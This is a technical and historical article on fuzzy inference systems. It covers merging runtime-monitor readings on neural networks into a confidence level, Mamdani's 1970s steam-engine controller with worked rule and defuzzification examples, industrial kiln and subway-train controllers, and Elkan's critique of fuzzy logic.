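# Fuzzy inference systems that turn monitor readings into a confidence level

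## Monitors, confidence levels and fuzzy sets

A fuzzy inference system takes in numbers, works out how well each one fits categories such as "good" or "bad", applies if-then rules to those categories, and returns a single number or label. Engineers have used such systems since the 1970s, mostly to control machines. Since the early 2000s, some have also used them for safety, to merge the results of several checking programs into one confidence level. This level is a value from 0 to 1, or a word, for how far a pilot, a driver or a control computer can trust a neural network at that moment.

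The neural network here is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. Each checking program is a monitor, which runs beside the learned component and measures something related to whether the component's output should be trusted. A monitor reading is the number a monitor gives at one moment. Scaling readings as errors, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is convenient.

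### Why a learned component needs watching

Testing before release works tolerably well for ordinary software because someone has specified what it should do, but nobody can specify what every possible pedestrian looks like to a camera. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this missing specification as one of four obstacles. The others are that engineers can hardly trace how a network reached its answer, that the range of possible inputs is too large to test, and that networks often give wrong answers with high scores.

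The high scores rule out the simplest remedy, which would be to use the network's own scores as a measure of confidence. A network that sorts images into classes usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw outputs into scores that look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But softmax only normalises numbers, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, and nothing in it ensures that classifications scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

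Monitors can check a learned component's input, internal activity or output. Some use ordinary image processing to detect water drops on a lens, odd lighting or a noisy sensor. Others estimate how far the input lies from the training data, a distance that *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) treats as a measure of uncertainty about the component's behaviour. One way to estimate this distance is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images; a large rebuilding error then indicates an unfamiliar image. A monitor can also compare the pattern of active neurons inside the component with the patterns from training. If the network keeps learning while it runs, its current error of fit can also serve as a reading. Finally, a monitor can check the output for implausible results, such as a car that appears and disappears between video frames, or compare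 it with laser scanner readings.

All of these are proxies. An unfamiliar image need not fool the network, and a familiar one sometimes does.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows how loose the proxies can be. They used three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the detector's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with their spread in the training set. The third compared values from the layer just before the network's output with those from earlier correct detections.

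The detector made a mistake in 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The table gives percentages of all images. Its final column, calculated from the other figures, shows the errors each monitor would have caught if it had rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
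| Distance from training data | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected two in five images to do so. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance.

The order changed when the experimenters added random noise to the images. At the lightest of three noise levels, the detector failed on 31.9% of the images. The monitor of image properties rejected practically all of them, while the monitor of internal values rejected about 15%. At the heaviest level, the detector failed on 81.6%, the image monitor rejected 100%, and the internal monitor rejected about 13%. The image monitor was therefore far too strict in light noise and roughly right in heavy noise, while the internal monitor missed most of the failures in both. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable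 Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor that is perfectly safe because it rejects everything, and points out that safety achieved this way sacrifices the system's performance.

Dario and colleagues deliberately used simple monitors to illustrate a classification of monitoring methods, and they say the resulting availability is too low for a safety-critical system. Better monitors exist, but combining them is still difficult because an aircraft or a car has to do one thing at a time. It can carry on, switch to a simpler controller, brake, or hand control to a human. Braking and handing over control are themselves dangerous, and an emergency stop on a motorway may be worse than the error that prompted it. The system must therefore combine several readings that partly disagree into one value it can act on. Ferreira and colleagues consider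 the best way to combine monitors an open problem.

The runway experiment rejected an image if any monitor flagged it, which discards the strength of each monitor's response. A fuzzy system keeps this information. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes one, called FuzzOD, for a car that parks itself. It compares the output of the car's object detector with separate estimates of depth and motion, and uses fuzzy logic to map their agreement to a level of risk. When the experimenters put an animal of a kind absent from the training data in the car's way, the detector usually failed to recognise it. FuzzOD's risk level rose, and a separate safety function stopped the car. The account is brief and gives no rate of false alarms, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

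### Three things a confidence level can mean

Suppose the merged value is 0.8. This number can mean three different things, so reading it as "80% sure" may be wrong.

A confidence level may be a degree of truth. "The image is sharp" is nearly true of a slightly blurred image, and 0.8 expresses how close to true it is. This doesn't imply any doubt about the amount of blur, which may be known to the nearest pixel.

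A confidence level may be a degree of belief, which is how strongly the evidence supports a claim that is either true or false, such as "the runway lies inside the box the detector drew". New evidence changes the degree of belief even though the runway has not moved. In some theories of belief, both the claim and its opposite can have little support when there is little evidence.

The confidence level may instead be the probability that the output is correct, so that the output is right in eight out of ten moments rated 0.8. Engineers call this agreement between the stated value and the observed frequency "calibration", and they can test for it by counting how often the output is right at each confidence level.

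A muddy camera lens shows how the first meaning differs from the other two. If mud covers half of the lens, "the lens is dirty" is true to a degree of about 0.5, and the camera certainly captures half the road. If a car comes from a fleet in which half the lenses are completely covered in mud and half are clean, and nobody has inspected its lens, that lens is dirty with probability 0.5. Its camera captures either the whole road or none of it, which calls for a different precaution.

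Degrees of truth and degrees of belief also combine by different rules. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes a long-running dispute in artificial intelligence to confusion between the two. Degrees of truth are usually compositional, meaning that the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. Degrees of belief and probabilities cannot be compositional. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, give the example of sun at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. The chance of both cannot be calculated from the two separate chances alone, because the weather at noon affects the weather at midnight.

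Combining the probabilities from two monitors requires data on how often the conditions they check occur together. Suppose the sensor is healthy with probability 0.6 and the input is familiar with probability 0.6. The probability that both are true is 0.36 if the two are independent, 0.6 if they always occur together, and 0.2 if they coincide as seldom as possible.

### Zadeh's fuzzy sets

Fuzzy inference systems calculate with degrees of truth, an approach that goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) begins with classes that have no sharp boundary, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, while a fuzzy set contains it to a degree between 0 and 1. The curve that gives the degree for every possible value is the set's membership function. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a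 degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". Somebody else could choose a different curve, but the calculations based on any chosen curve are exact.

Zadeh then redefined the three basic operations of logic. If a thing belongs to A with degree a and to B with degree b, then:

- A AND B has the degree min(a, b), the smaller of the two;
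- A OR B has the degree max(a, b), the larger of the two;
- NOT A has the degree 1 − a, the complement.

When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules give the same answers as ordinary logic. For degrees between 0 and 1, some laws of ordinary logic still hold and others fail. For example, "good or not good" is always true in ordinary logic and always has probability 1, but if "good" has a degree of 0.4, the fuzzy rules give the whole statement a degree of max(0.4, 0.6) = 0.6.

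The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives two standard alternatives to the minimum for AND: the product, a × b, and the Łukasiewicz rule, max(a + b − 1, 0), named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. For two degrees of 0.6, the three rules yield 0.6, 0.36 and 0.2. These match the values in the example of the sensor and the input, because the minimum is the highest probability that two events can jointly have and the Łukasiewicz rule gives the lowest. For OR, the maximum is the lowest probability that at least one of two events can have. Anyone who misreads Zadeh's degrees as probabilities will therefore err towards overconfidence in both cases, giving "all monitors are good" its highest possible probability and "some monitor is bad" its lowest.

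The minimum also depends only on the lowest degree. Degrees of 0.4 and 1 produce 0.4, and so do 0.4 and 0.4, although a second doubtful reading would worry most people.

Eight years later, Zadeh (1973) introduced linguistic variables and fuzzy rules in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*. A linguistic variable takes words or phrases as its values instead of numbers. Height is a linguistic variable if its values are "tall", "not tall", "very tall" and so on. Each word labels a fuzzy set. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, "several" fits 5 and 6 fully, 4 and 7 to the degree 0.8, and 3 and 8 to the degree 0.5. A modifier changes the degrees across the whole set. "Very", for instance, squares each degree, so something tall to the degree 0.8 is very tall to the degree 0.64.

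Such variables allow conditional statements whose terms are all fuzzy, such as "if x is small then y is very large". A rule for monitors has the same form, such as "if the sensor error is good and the distance from the training data is good, then confidence is high". Zadeh had in mind economics, psychology and medicine, where he thought precise mathematics was of little use for describing behaviour as complicated as that of people. Ebrahim Mamdani's work on a steam engine soon added the step from rules to a single output number.

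### One reading, three sets

Take a single monitor reading x between 0 and 1, and three fuzzy sets called "good", "normal" and "bad". Their membership functions are triangles with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, each falling in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring peak (for "good" and "bad", only half of the triangle lies on the scale). As formulas:

- good(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x)
- normal(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|
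- bad(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

A reading of 0.3 is then good to the degree 0.4, normal to the degree 0.6, and not bad at all.

The 0.6 is the degree to which the measured reading, 0.3, fits the word "normal". It is not a probability, because no chance is involved in that fit. The three degrees add up to 1, as probabilities over three outcomes would, but only because of how the triangles overlap. If the middle triangle reached zero 0.6 away from its peak instead of 0.5, the same reading would be normal to the degree 0.67, even though the sensor, the network and the chance of a wrong output had not changed. To estimate the probability that the output is correct, someone would have to collect many moments with readings near 0.3 and count how often the output was correct. In 1965, Zadeh described the notion of a fuzzy set as "completely nonstatistical in nature".

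What the degrees do offer shows up beside the usual alternative, a single threshold. Here an alarm goes off above 0.5:

| Reading | Good | Normal | Bad | Alarm above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | no |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | no |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |

The alarm turns on when a reading rises from 0.49 to 0.51, which hardly changes the membership degrees, but not when it rises from 0.10 to 0.49, which changes them a great deal. The threshold is a bigger problem with two monitors. Two readings of 0.49 raise no alarm, but readings of 0.51 and 0 do, although the first pair is clearly more worrying. A rule base, the full list of if-then rules, can rank the two cases sensibly because it uses the degrees.

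Fuzzy sets take more design work than a threshold, which is a single number to justify. Two monitors with three sets each need six membership functions and allow nine combinations of categories, and someone has to decide what each combination means for confidence. The system still needs a threshold eventually, since a car either brakes or does not. Zadeh suggested setting two cut-offs on a degree of membership, with "belongs" above the upper one, "does not belong" below the lower one and "indeterminate" in between. A fuzzy monitor applies the threshold after combining the readings, which is useful only if the combined value follows the real risk of a wrong output. The definitions of 1965 and 1973 do not guarantee that it will. The triangular membership functions and the rules come from a designer's judgement or from data.

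## Mamdani's steam-engine controller and its inference, step by step (1974–1975)

Ebrahim Mamdani, an electrical engineer at Queen Mary College in London, came to fuzzy rules through research on machines that learn. He and Assilian, a doctoral student there, wanted to know whether published learning controllers would work on a real plant, since most researchers had only simulated them. The learning controllers did badly, but a list of if-then rules in words, meant to help them learn, worked surprisingly well.

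Mamdani published the controller in *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (1974). In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999), Mamdani and Assilian described the verbal strategy as "far better than expected in its own right". Assilian's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems* (1974), gives the fullest account, including every rule and membership degree.

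### The engine

The plant was a model steam engine with a boiler. Electric heaters boiled the water, and a computer could set them to any of 32 levels. The throttle was a small brass plate with ten holes of increasing size, and a motor turned it to put one hole in front of the boiler's opening. A heat-sensitive resistor gave the steam pressure, and a tachometer on the crank gave the speed.

Each control affected both measurements. More heat raised the pressure, which made the engine run faster. A wider throttle raised the speed and used up steam, lowering the pressure. When Assilian tested the engine with sudden changes of heat and throttle, its response depended on the size and direction of the change and on its starting state. The speed signal was noisy, and the throttle had too little effect in some positions and too much in others. Assilian could have corrected these faults but left them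 in because he thought they would make a more interesting test for the learning and fuzzy controllers.

Every ten seconds, a computer with 8K of memory calculated the pressure error (how far the pressure was from its target), the speed error, and the change in each since the last sample. It rounded each of these four inputs to a scale of 13 or 14 steps. The two outputs were a change in heat of up to seven steps either way and a change in throttle of up to two.

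### From an inconsistent teacher to a list of rules

In the original plan, a learning controller would be trained to copy a human operator running the engine. The operator was Assilian himself, who read the state of the engine from a teletype. On three different days he started from the same state and took the engine along three different paths. In one recorded run, he added three steps of heat, then decided ten seconds later that this was too much and removed one. Because he responded to the same situation in different ways, the controller had learned very little even after many days of training. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, recalled that it failed to learn a strategy from nothing before the steam engine ran out of water.

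Assilian concluded that the operator knew what to do but could not turn this knowledge into consistent numbers. He therefore wrote the knowledge down in words and used fuzzy sets to convert it into numbers. He imagined all possible states of the engine as a space, divided it into areas, and wrote a policy for each area. He again relied on his own expertise, and by then he had built the engine's electronics and measured its behaviour in a long series of tests.

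The words ran from "negative big" through "zero" to "positive big", and Assilian chose the membership degrees by judgement. For example, a pressure error of +3 was "positive big" to degree 0.1, and errors of +4, +5 and +6 were "positive big" to degrees 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The first version had 11 rules each for the heater and the throttle. In plain English, one heater rule was to increase the heat by a big amount if the pressure was far below its target and not already rising fairly fast.

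With these rules the pressure climbed well but then wandered around its target. The software logged which rules contributed to each action, and Assilian used the log to trace the problem to three heater rules. Under one, the controller did nothing when the pressure was close to its target and moving slowly in either direction, so it did not correct a slow drift away. The other two responded too weakly once the pressure had left the target. He narrowed the first rule, strengthened the other two and added four new ones. He also deleted two throttle rules that had sometimes kept the speed just short of its target by counteracting any fast approach.

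The second version had 24 rules, 15 for the heater and 9 for the throttle, and Assilian saw no need to change it further. He had kept the fuzzy sets the same throughout, because redefining a set such as "positive big" would alter every rule that used it.

Mamdani also tried a more elaborate version with about 30 rules, in which pressure and speed both influenced heat and throttle. It kept the throttle nearly shut until the pressure had built up, much as a driver starts a steam locomotive. The engine ran this way but did not reach its targets any sooner. Pressure dipped when the throttle opened, because no rule added heat to make up for the steam used.

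### How good was it?

Assilian had first built conventional controllers as a benchmark. A PI controller responds to the present error and to the error accumulated so far, and a PID controller also responds to the error's rate of change. He calculated the settings for both from a rough mathematical model of the engine, and both overshot the target pressure by a wide margin. He then switched to a variant of the PI controller with a single adjustable parameter, without tuning the first two further on the engine. He increased this parameter in steps until the pressure response was very good.

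Assilian compared this tuned controller with the fuzzy rules by plotting the best pressure response of each on one graph, and he found it difficult to choose between them. He reported the same for speed. Gaines and Shaw later wrote that the rules "compared favorably" with a PID controller tuned for optimum performance, which is a stronger claim than Assilian's results support. He tested on one engine, judged a few plotted runs by eye, and had tuned both controllers himself. That is enough to show the then-new result that rules in everyday words can do about as well as a decent conventional controller.

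The designer of a conventional controller could use established theory to analyse whether the system would be stable, an advantage that the plots could not show. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976), the proceedings of a workshop, includes a discussion in which an engineer raised the lack of any such theory for fuzzy controllers. Mamdani replied that stability proofs depend on mathematical models, which are themselves inexact, and that common-sense rules could not produce runaway instability. His point about models is fair, but his claim about common-sense rules is an expectation, and somebody still has to check that the rules are sensible.

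Because the finished fuzzy controller always gave the same output for the same state, Assilian also used it to train two kinds of learning controller on every possible combination of inputs. They copied its throttle policy almost perfectly but differed from its heater policy in about 16% of states, sometimes seriously. When the pressure was just below its target and rising very fast, the fuzzy rules cut the heat to avoid overshooting, while the learning controllers increased it. Assilian concluded that the percentage of matching outputs is a poor measure of a controller because it counts a slightly different action and a dangerous one as equal mistakes.

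He also noticed that if multiplication replaced the minimum in the fuzzy calculation and addition replaced the maximum, the arithmetic would be the same as in his learning controllers. An algorithm could then adjust the membership degrees from data. Assilian thought this feasible but advised against it, because it would defeat the purpose of starting from words. Other researchers took this approach in the 1980s.

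### What one rule does

The kind of fuzzy inference system that Mamdani and Assilian built is now called a Mamdani system. A typical rule has the form "if x₁ is A and x₂ is B, then y is C", where A, B and C are fuzzy sets. The system merges the fuzzy sets that its rules produce, then reduces the result to one number.

The calculation begins by looking up the degrees A(x₁) and B(x₂) to which the current readings belong to the sets in the rule. This step is called fuzzification. Zadeh's minimum for AND then gives the rule's firing strength, the degree to which the readings meet its conditions:

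w = min(A(x₁), B(x₂))

The firing strength limits how far the rule can support its conclusion. The system cuts off the top of the output set C at the height w, so that each possible output y keeps the degree

min(w, C(y))

A rule whose conditions fully hold contributes its whole output set. A rule with a firing strength of zero contributes nothing.

Both formulas are a special case of a more general one by Zadeh, which also accepts inputs that are themselves fuzzy, such as "the pressure is roughly 3". For a rule with a single condition, if a(x) is the degree to which the input might be x, the output set is

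C′(y) = maxₓ min(a(x), A(x), C(y))

For an exact reading, a(x) is 1 at that reading and 0 everywhere else. Only that reading affects the maximum, so the formula reduces to min(A(x), C(y)) at that value of x. Assilian used exact readings to save computing time, though he thought fuzzy readings might help with noisy instruments.

The learning controllers went wrong, for example, when the pressure was one step below its target and approaching it at the fastest rate on the scale. Mamdani's heater rule for this case is that if the pressure is just below its target and approaching it at a big or medium rate, the heat is reduced by a medium amount.

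- An error of one step counts as "just below" to the degree 0.6.
- The rate is "big" to the degree 1 and "medium" to the degree 0.2. OR takes the larger value, 1.
- The firing strength is min(0.6, 1) = 0.6.
- For heat cuts of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 steps, the set "medium cut" has the degrees 0.2, 0.7, 1, 0.7 and 0.2. Clipping it at 0.6 leaves 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

No other heater rule fires in this state. The clipped set has a flat top from 3 to 5 steps, so the controller takes the midpoint and cuts the heat by 4 steps.

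In some states no rule fired, and the controller left the heat unchanged. This happened, for example, when the pressure was far above its target but falling at the fastest rate on the scale. Leaving the heat unchanged is a reasonable default when the pressure is already returning to its target, but a monitor that has to report a confidence level needs a different default or a rule base without gaps.

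### Two monitor readings

The same steps turn monitor readings into a confidence level. Suppose one monitor gives 0.3 and another gives 0.8. With the triangles from the previous section, the first reading is partly good and partly normal, and the second is partly normal and partly bad.

The confidence level y needs fuzzy sets as well. Let "low", "medium" and "high" be triangles with peaks at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each falling to zero at a distance of 0.25 from its peak:

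- low(y) = max(0, 1 − 4|y − 0.25|)
- medium(y) = max(0, 1 − 4|y − 0.5|)
- high(y) = max(0, 1 − 4|y − 0.75|)

The rule base treats the two monitors alike, so "good and bad" has the same conclusion as "bad and good":

- good and good, or good and normal: confidence is high;
- good and bad, or normal and normal: confidence is medium;
- normal and bad, or bad and bad: confidence is low.

Together these rules cover all nine combinations. Every reading also belongs to at least one category to a degree of 0.5 or more, so some rule always fires with a strength of at least 0.5 and the system never lacks an answer. For readings of 0.3 and 0.8, four combinations have a firing strength above zero:

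| First reading, 0.3 | Second reading, 0.8 | Firing strength | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, 0.4 | normal, 0.4 | 0.4 | high |
| good, 0.4 | bad, 0.6 | 0.4 | medium |
| normal, 0.6 | normal, 0.4 | 0.4 | medium |
| normal, 0.6 | bad, 0.6 | 0.6 | low |

The system clips "low" at 0.6 and the other two output sets at 0.4. It then merges them by taking the highest degree at each value of y. If rule k has the firing strength wₖ and the output set Cₖ, the merged set is

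μ(y) = maxₖ min(wₖ, Cₖ(y))

In this example the merged set looks like a high step on the left followed by a longer, lower one:

| Confidence level y | Merged degree μ(y) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 4y, rising to 0.6 |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 2 − 4y, falling to 0.4 |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 4 − 4y, falling to 0 |

The shape reflects the disagreement between the monitors, with most support for low confidence but a good deal for medium and high confidence too. Assilian used the shape of the output to find faults in his rules. A low, flat output meant that no rule fitted the situation well, and two separate peaks meant that at least two rules contradicted each other. A single confidence level doesn't show either warning, so it's worth logging the merged set as well.

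When rule outputs are merged by maximum, several rules with the same conclusion and strength have no more effect than one. In the example, two rules conclude that confidence is medium, each with a strength of 0.4, and the result would be the same with one such rule or ten.

This can hide a mistake in the rule base. Suppose a designer decides that one bad reading should make confidence low, and changes the conclusion of the "good and bad" rule from medium to low. For readings of 0.3 and 0.8, the confidence level stays the same, because another rule already gives "low" a strength of 0.6 and "normal and normal" still gives "medium" a strength of 0.4. For readings of 0 and 1, however, "good and bad" is the only rule that fires, so the change halves the confidence level from 0.5 to 0.25. A test that used only the first pair of readings would not detect the change.

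At the 1976 workshop, Gaines reported that analysis had shown the steam-engine controller to be very robust and insensitive to small changes in its structure. This helps when the membership degrees are rough guesses, but it also means that good behaviour in a handful of tests is weak evidence that every rule is right.

### From a shape to a number

Reducing the merged set to a single number is called defuzzification. Three common methods give different answers here.

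The mean of maximum method returns the midpoint of the values of y at which the merged set is highest. Assilian used it for the steam engine. In the two-reading example, the highest part runs from 0.15 to 0.35, so the confidence level is 0.25.

The centroid is the point at which the shape would balance if it were cut out of cardboard:

y* = ∫ y μ(y) dy / ∫ μ(y) dy

Here the integral in the denominator, which is the area of the shape, is 0.41, and the one in the numerator is 0.1925. The confidence level is 0.1925 / 0.41, or about 0.47.

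The weighted average of peaks skips the merged shape. It takes the peak of each output set and weights it by the highest firing strength for that set:

(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.65 / 1.4 ≈ 0.46

This is much quicker to compute than the centroid and usually gives a value close to it. It also resembles the calculation in a Takagi–Sugeno system, whose rules have numbers or formulas as conclusions instead of fuzzy sets.

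The centroid and the weighted average use all the rules' conclusions, whereas the mean of maximum uses only the strongest. In the example, the mean of maximum ignores the support for medium and high confidence and returns 0.25, the same value it would return if both monitors gave the worst possible reading.

The mean of maximum can also jump. Keep the first reading at 0.3 and let the second one get worse:

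| Second reading | Low | Medium | High | Mean of maximum | Centroid | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.487 | 0.486 |
| 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.481 | 0.479 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.464 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.350 |

When the second reading reaches 0.75, "low" overtakes "medium" as the strongest conclusion, and the mean of maximum drops from 0.50 to 0.25. The firing strengths barely change, but the highest part of the merged set moves. The mean of maximum then stays at 0.25 however bad the second reading becomes, while the centroid hardly moves at the crossover and keeps falling afterwards. Using the mean of maximum therefore brings back the sudden switch that made a simple threshold unattractive.

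The steam engine's heater policy contained jumps of this kind. Suppose the pressure is as far above its target as the scale goes and is falling slowly. One rule calls for a medium cut in heat and another for a big cut. When the rate of fall is two steps, their firing strengths are 1 and 0.8, and the controller cuts the heat by 4. When the rate is one step, the strengths are 0.9 and 1, and the cut is 7, the largest the controller could make. The centroid would have given cuts of about 4.9 and 5.0 from the same rules. A boiler smooths out such jumps because its pressure changes slowly, but a confidence level that halves from one moment to the next could switch an aircraft to its backup controller and back.

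The centroid results also show, as claimed earlier, that a rule base can rank pairs of readings better than a threshold can. Two readings of 0.49 give a confidence level of about 0.51, while readings of 0.51 and 0, the less worrying pair, give about 0.74.

The centroid can't reach the ends of the scale. If both monitors give a perfect 0, only the "good and good" rule fires, and the merged set is the whole "high" triangle. This triangle runs from 0.5 to 1 and balances at its middle, so perfect readings produce a confidence level of 0.75. The worst possible readings produce 0.25 for the same reason. The centroid could be exactly 1 only if the shape had no width to the left of 1.

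Moving the peak of "high" to 1 helps, but a triangle that rises from 0.75 to a peak at 1 still has its centroid at about 0.92. The centroid would have limited the heater rules in the same way. Even a rule for a big cut, firing at full strength, would have reduced the heat by about 6.2 steps instead of 7. Assilian's mean of maximum could produce outputs across the whole range.

Designers can avoid the ceiling by letting the outer triangles extend past the ends of the scale, using the weighted average with peaks at 0 and 1, or stretching the centroid's actual range to fill the scale. In the example, stretching means subtracting 0.25 from the centroid and dividing by 0.5. Perfect readings then give 1, the worst give 0, and the confidence level for readings of 0.3 and 0.8 changes from 0.47 to 0.44. Neither figure is more correct, because stretching adds no information about the network. Any threshold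 for action has to take the ceiling into account. Without stretching, the confidence level in this example can't exceed 0.75, so the system would never reach a trust threshold of 0.8.

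## Industrial fuzzy control and the dispute over why it worked (1976–1994)

Assilian's steam engine was a laboratory model. Within a few years, engineers were using the same kind of rules to control cement kilns, and in the 1980s they applied them to subway trains.

### Cement kilns

A rotary kiln is a long, slowly turning tube in which a flame bakes ground limestone and clay into clinker, the main ingredient of cement. The clinker must be neither overburnt nor underburnt, and the flame's shape, the incoming air's temperature and the fan's speed all affect the result. Engineers first tried to automate kilns with mathematical models. According to an industry patent, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, the results were disappointing and no such system reached the market. Meanwhile, human operators managed with experience and rules of thumb.

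From the mid-1970s, Holmblad and Østergaard of the Danish firm F. L. Smidth used Mamdani's approach instead. They wrote the operators' practice as rules, using everyday terms such as "low", "OK" and "slightly", and a computer applied them.

Skjøth (1984), of the Oregon Portland Cement Company, described fuzzy control of a kiln that made 1,500 tons a day. Linear regression gave approximate relationships between changes in the process variables, and verbal rules set the corrective action. Skjøth reported smaller fluctuations, more stable running, and decisions that depended less on individual operators' views. But operators had previously controlled the kiln by hand, so the improvement may owe more to consistent automation than to fuzzy sets.

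### Stopping a subway train

*A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), the English version of a 1983 paper, describes a Hitachi controller designed to stop a train at a fixed point in a station. *Application of Fuzzy Theory for a Real System* (Yasunobu, 1988) covers automatic train operation on the subway in Sendai, Japan.

The controller received a pulse for about every centimetre of travel and a signal when the train passed a marker before the station. It calculated the speed every tenth of a second, which gave a resolution of only 0.36 km/h. Its output was one of nine brake settings, called notches. The braking force at any notch could be about 30% above or below its nominal value, depending on the brake pads, the air pressure and the weight of the train.

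Existing systems used a PID controller to make the train follow a planned speed curve. Skilled drivers did something else. They thought ahead to where the train would stop, and changed the notch as seldom as they could because every change jolts the passengers. Yasunobu and colleagues turned this practice into rules that grade the predicted result of an action:

- if holding the present notch will give a good stop, hold it;
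- if the train has not reached the marker and the ride is comfortable, leave the brake off;
- if the train has passed the marker and the ride is comfortable, apply notch 1;
- if changing the notch by n steps will give an accurate stop and the ride is comfortable, change it by n.

The last line stands for six rules, one for each integer n from −3 to 3 except 0, so the rule base has nine rules.

Comfort depends on the time t in seconds since the last notch change and on the size N of that change. A stop depends on the distance d between the predicted stopping point and the target, and on the permitted error e:

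- comfortable = 2(t − 1)/N, limited to the range from 0 to 1
- good stop = 1 if d is at most e, otherwise e/d
- accurate stop = e/(d + e)

Suppose the permitted error is 30 cm and the train has passed the marker. Holding the notch would carry it 60 cm too far, so "hold" scores 0.5. One more step of braking would stop it 10 cm from the target, which scores 0.75 for accuracy. If the last change was two steps, made 1.25 seconds ago, comfort scores only 0.25. AND takes the minimum of the two scores, so the change scores 0.25 and the controller holds. Half a second later, comfort has risen to 0.75, so the change scores 0.75 and the controller brakes harder.

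The controller carries out the rule with the highest score, without merging output sets or computing a centroid. This could make it switch rapidly between two notches, but the comfort condition requires at least a second between changes. A good stop also scores higher than an accurate one at the same distance, which favours leaving the brake setting unchanged.

The engineers simulated this controller and a PID controller on level track and on 0.5% slopes up and down, with brakes at nominal strength and 30% stronger or weaker. The fuzzy controller changed the notch about half as often as the PID controller and stopped within 10 cm of the target. The PID controller was better at following a planned speed curve despite disturbances, but the engineers considered this unimportant for driving a train.

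However, the test changed several things at once. The fuzzy controller predicted the stopping point, while the PID controller followed a curve. Whenever the brake notch had stayed the same for about two seconds, the fuzzy controller also calculated the actual deceleration from the distance travelled and used it in its next predictions. A controller with the same predictions and an ordinary numerical penalty for jolts and stopping errors might have done as well. The simulation therefore supports the drivers' strategy more clearly than it supports fuzzy logic.

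### A theorem about two truth values

By the early 1990s, fuzzy controllers were also working in camcorders and car gearboxes, while logicians still attacked the theory. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, claimed in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993) that the limitations of fuzzy logic had done no harm in control because the controllers were so simple. A year later, Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) published a revised version under the same title, with replies from 22 other researchers, including Mamdani and Zadeh.

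Elkan's formal argument starts from Zadeh's rules for AND, OR and NOT and adds a fourth: statements that are logically equivalent must have the same degree of truth. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" can take either of two equivalent forms. If A has the degree a and B has the degree b, Zadeh's rules give these forms the following degrees:

- NOT (A AND NOT B): max(1 − a, b)
- B OR (NOT A AND NOT B): max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b))

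In an example from the reply by Wang, Tan and Tan, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 give results of 0.7 and 0.6. The fourth rule requires these results to be equal, so no two statements could have the degrees 0.3 and 0.6. The same conflict arises whenever a is less than b and a + b is less than 1. Elkan then swapped A and B and replaced them with their opposites, which excluded all remaining combinations except b = a and b = 1 − a. Every statement would therefore have either the same degree or its complement. If any statement is completely true, the only possible degrees are 0 and 1.

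Most of the fuzzy logicians rejected the fourth rule. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that nobody in their field had seriously proposed it for equivalences taken from ordinary logic. They traced the trouble to the second form, which under Zadeh's rules equals "(NOT A OR B) AND (B OR NOT B)" and so contains the law that B is either true or not true. Fuzzy logic omits this law by design. Enrique Ruspini, of the research institute SRI International, concluded that Elkan had merely found that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems.

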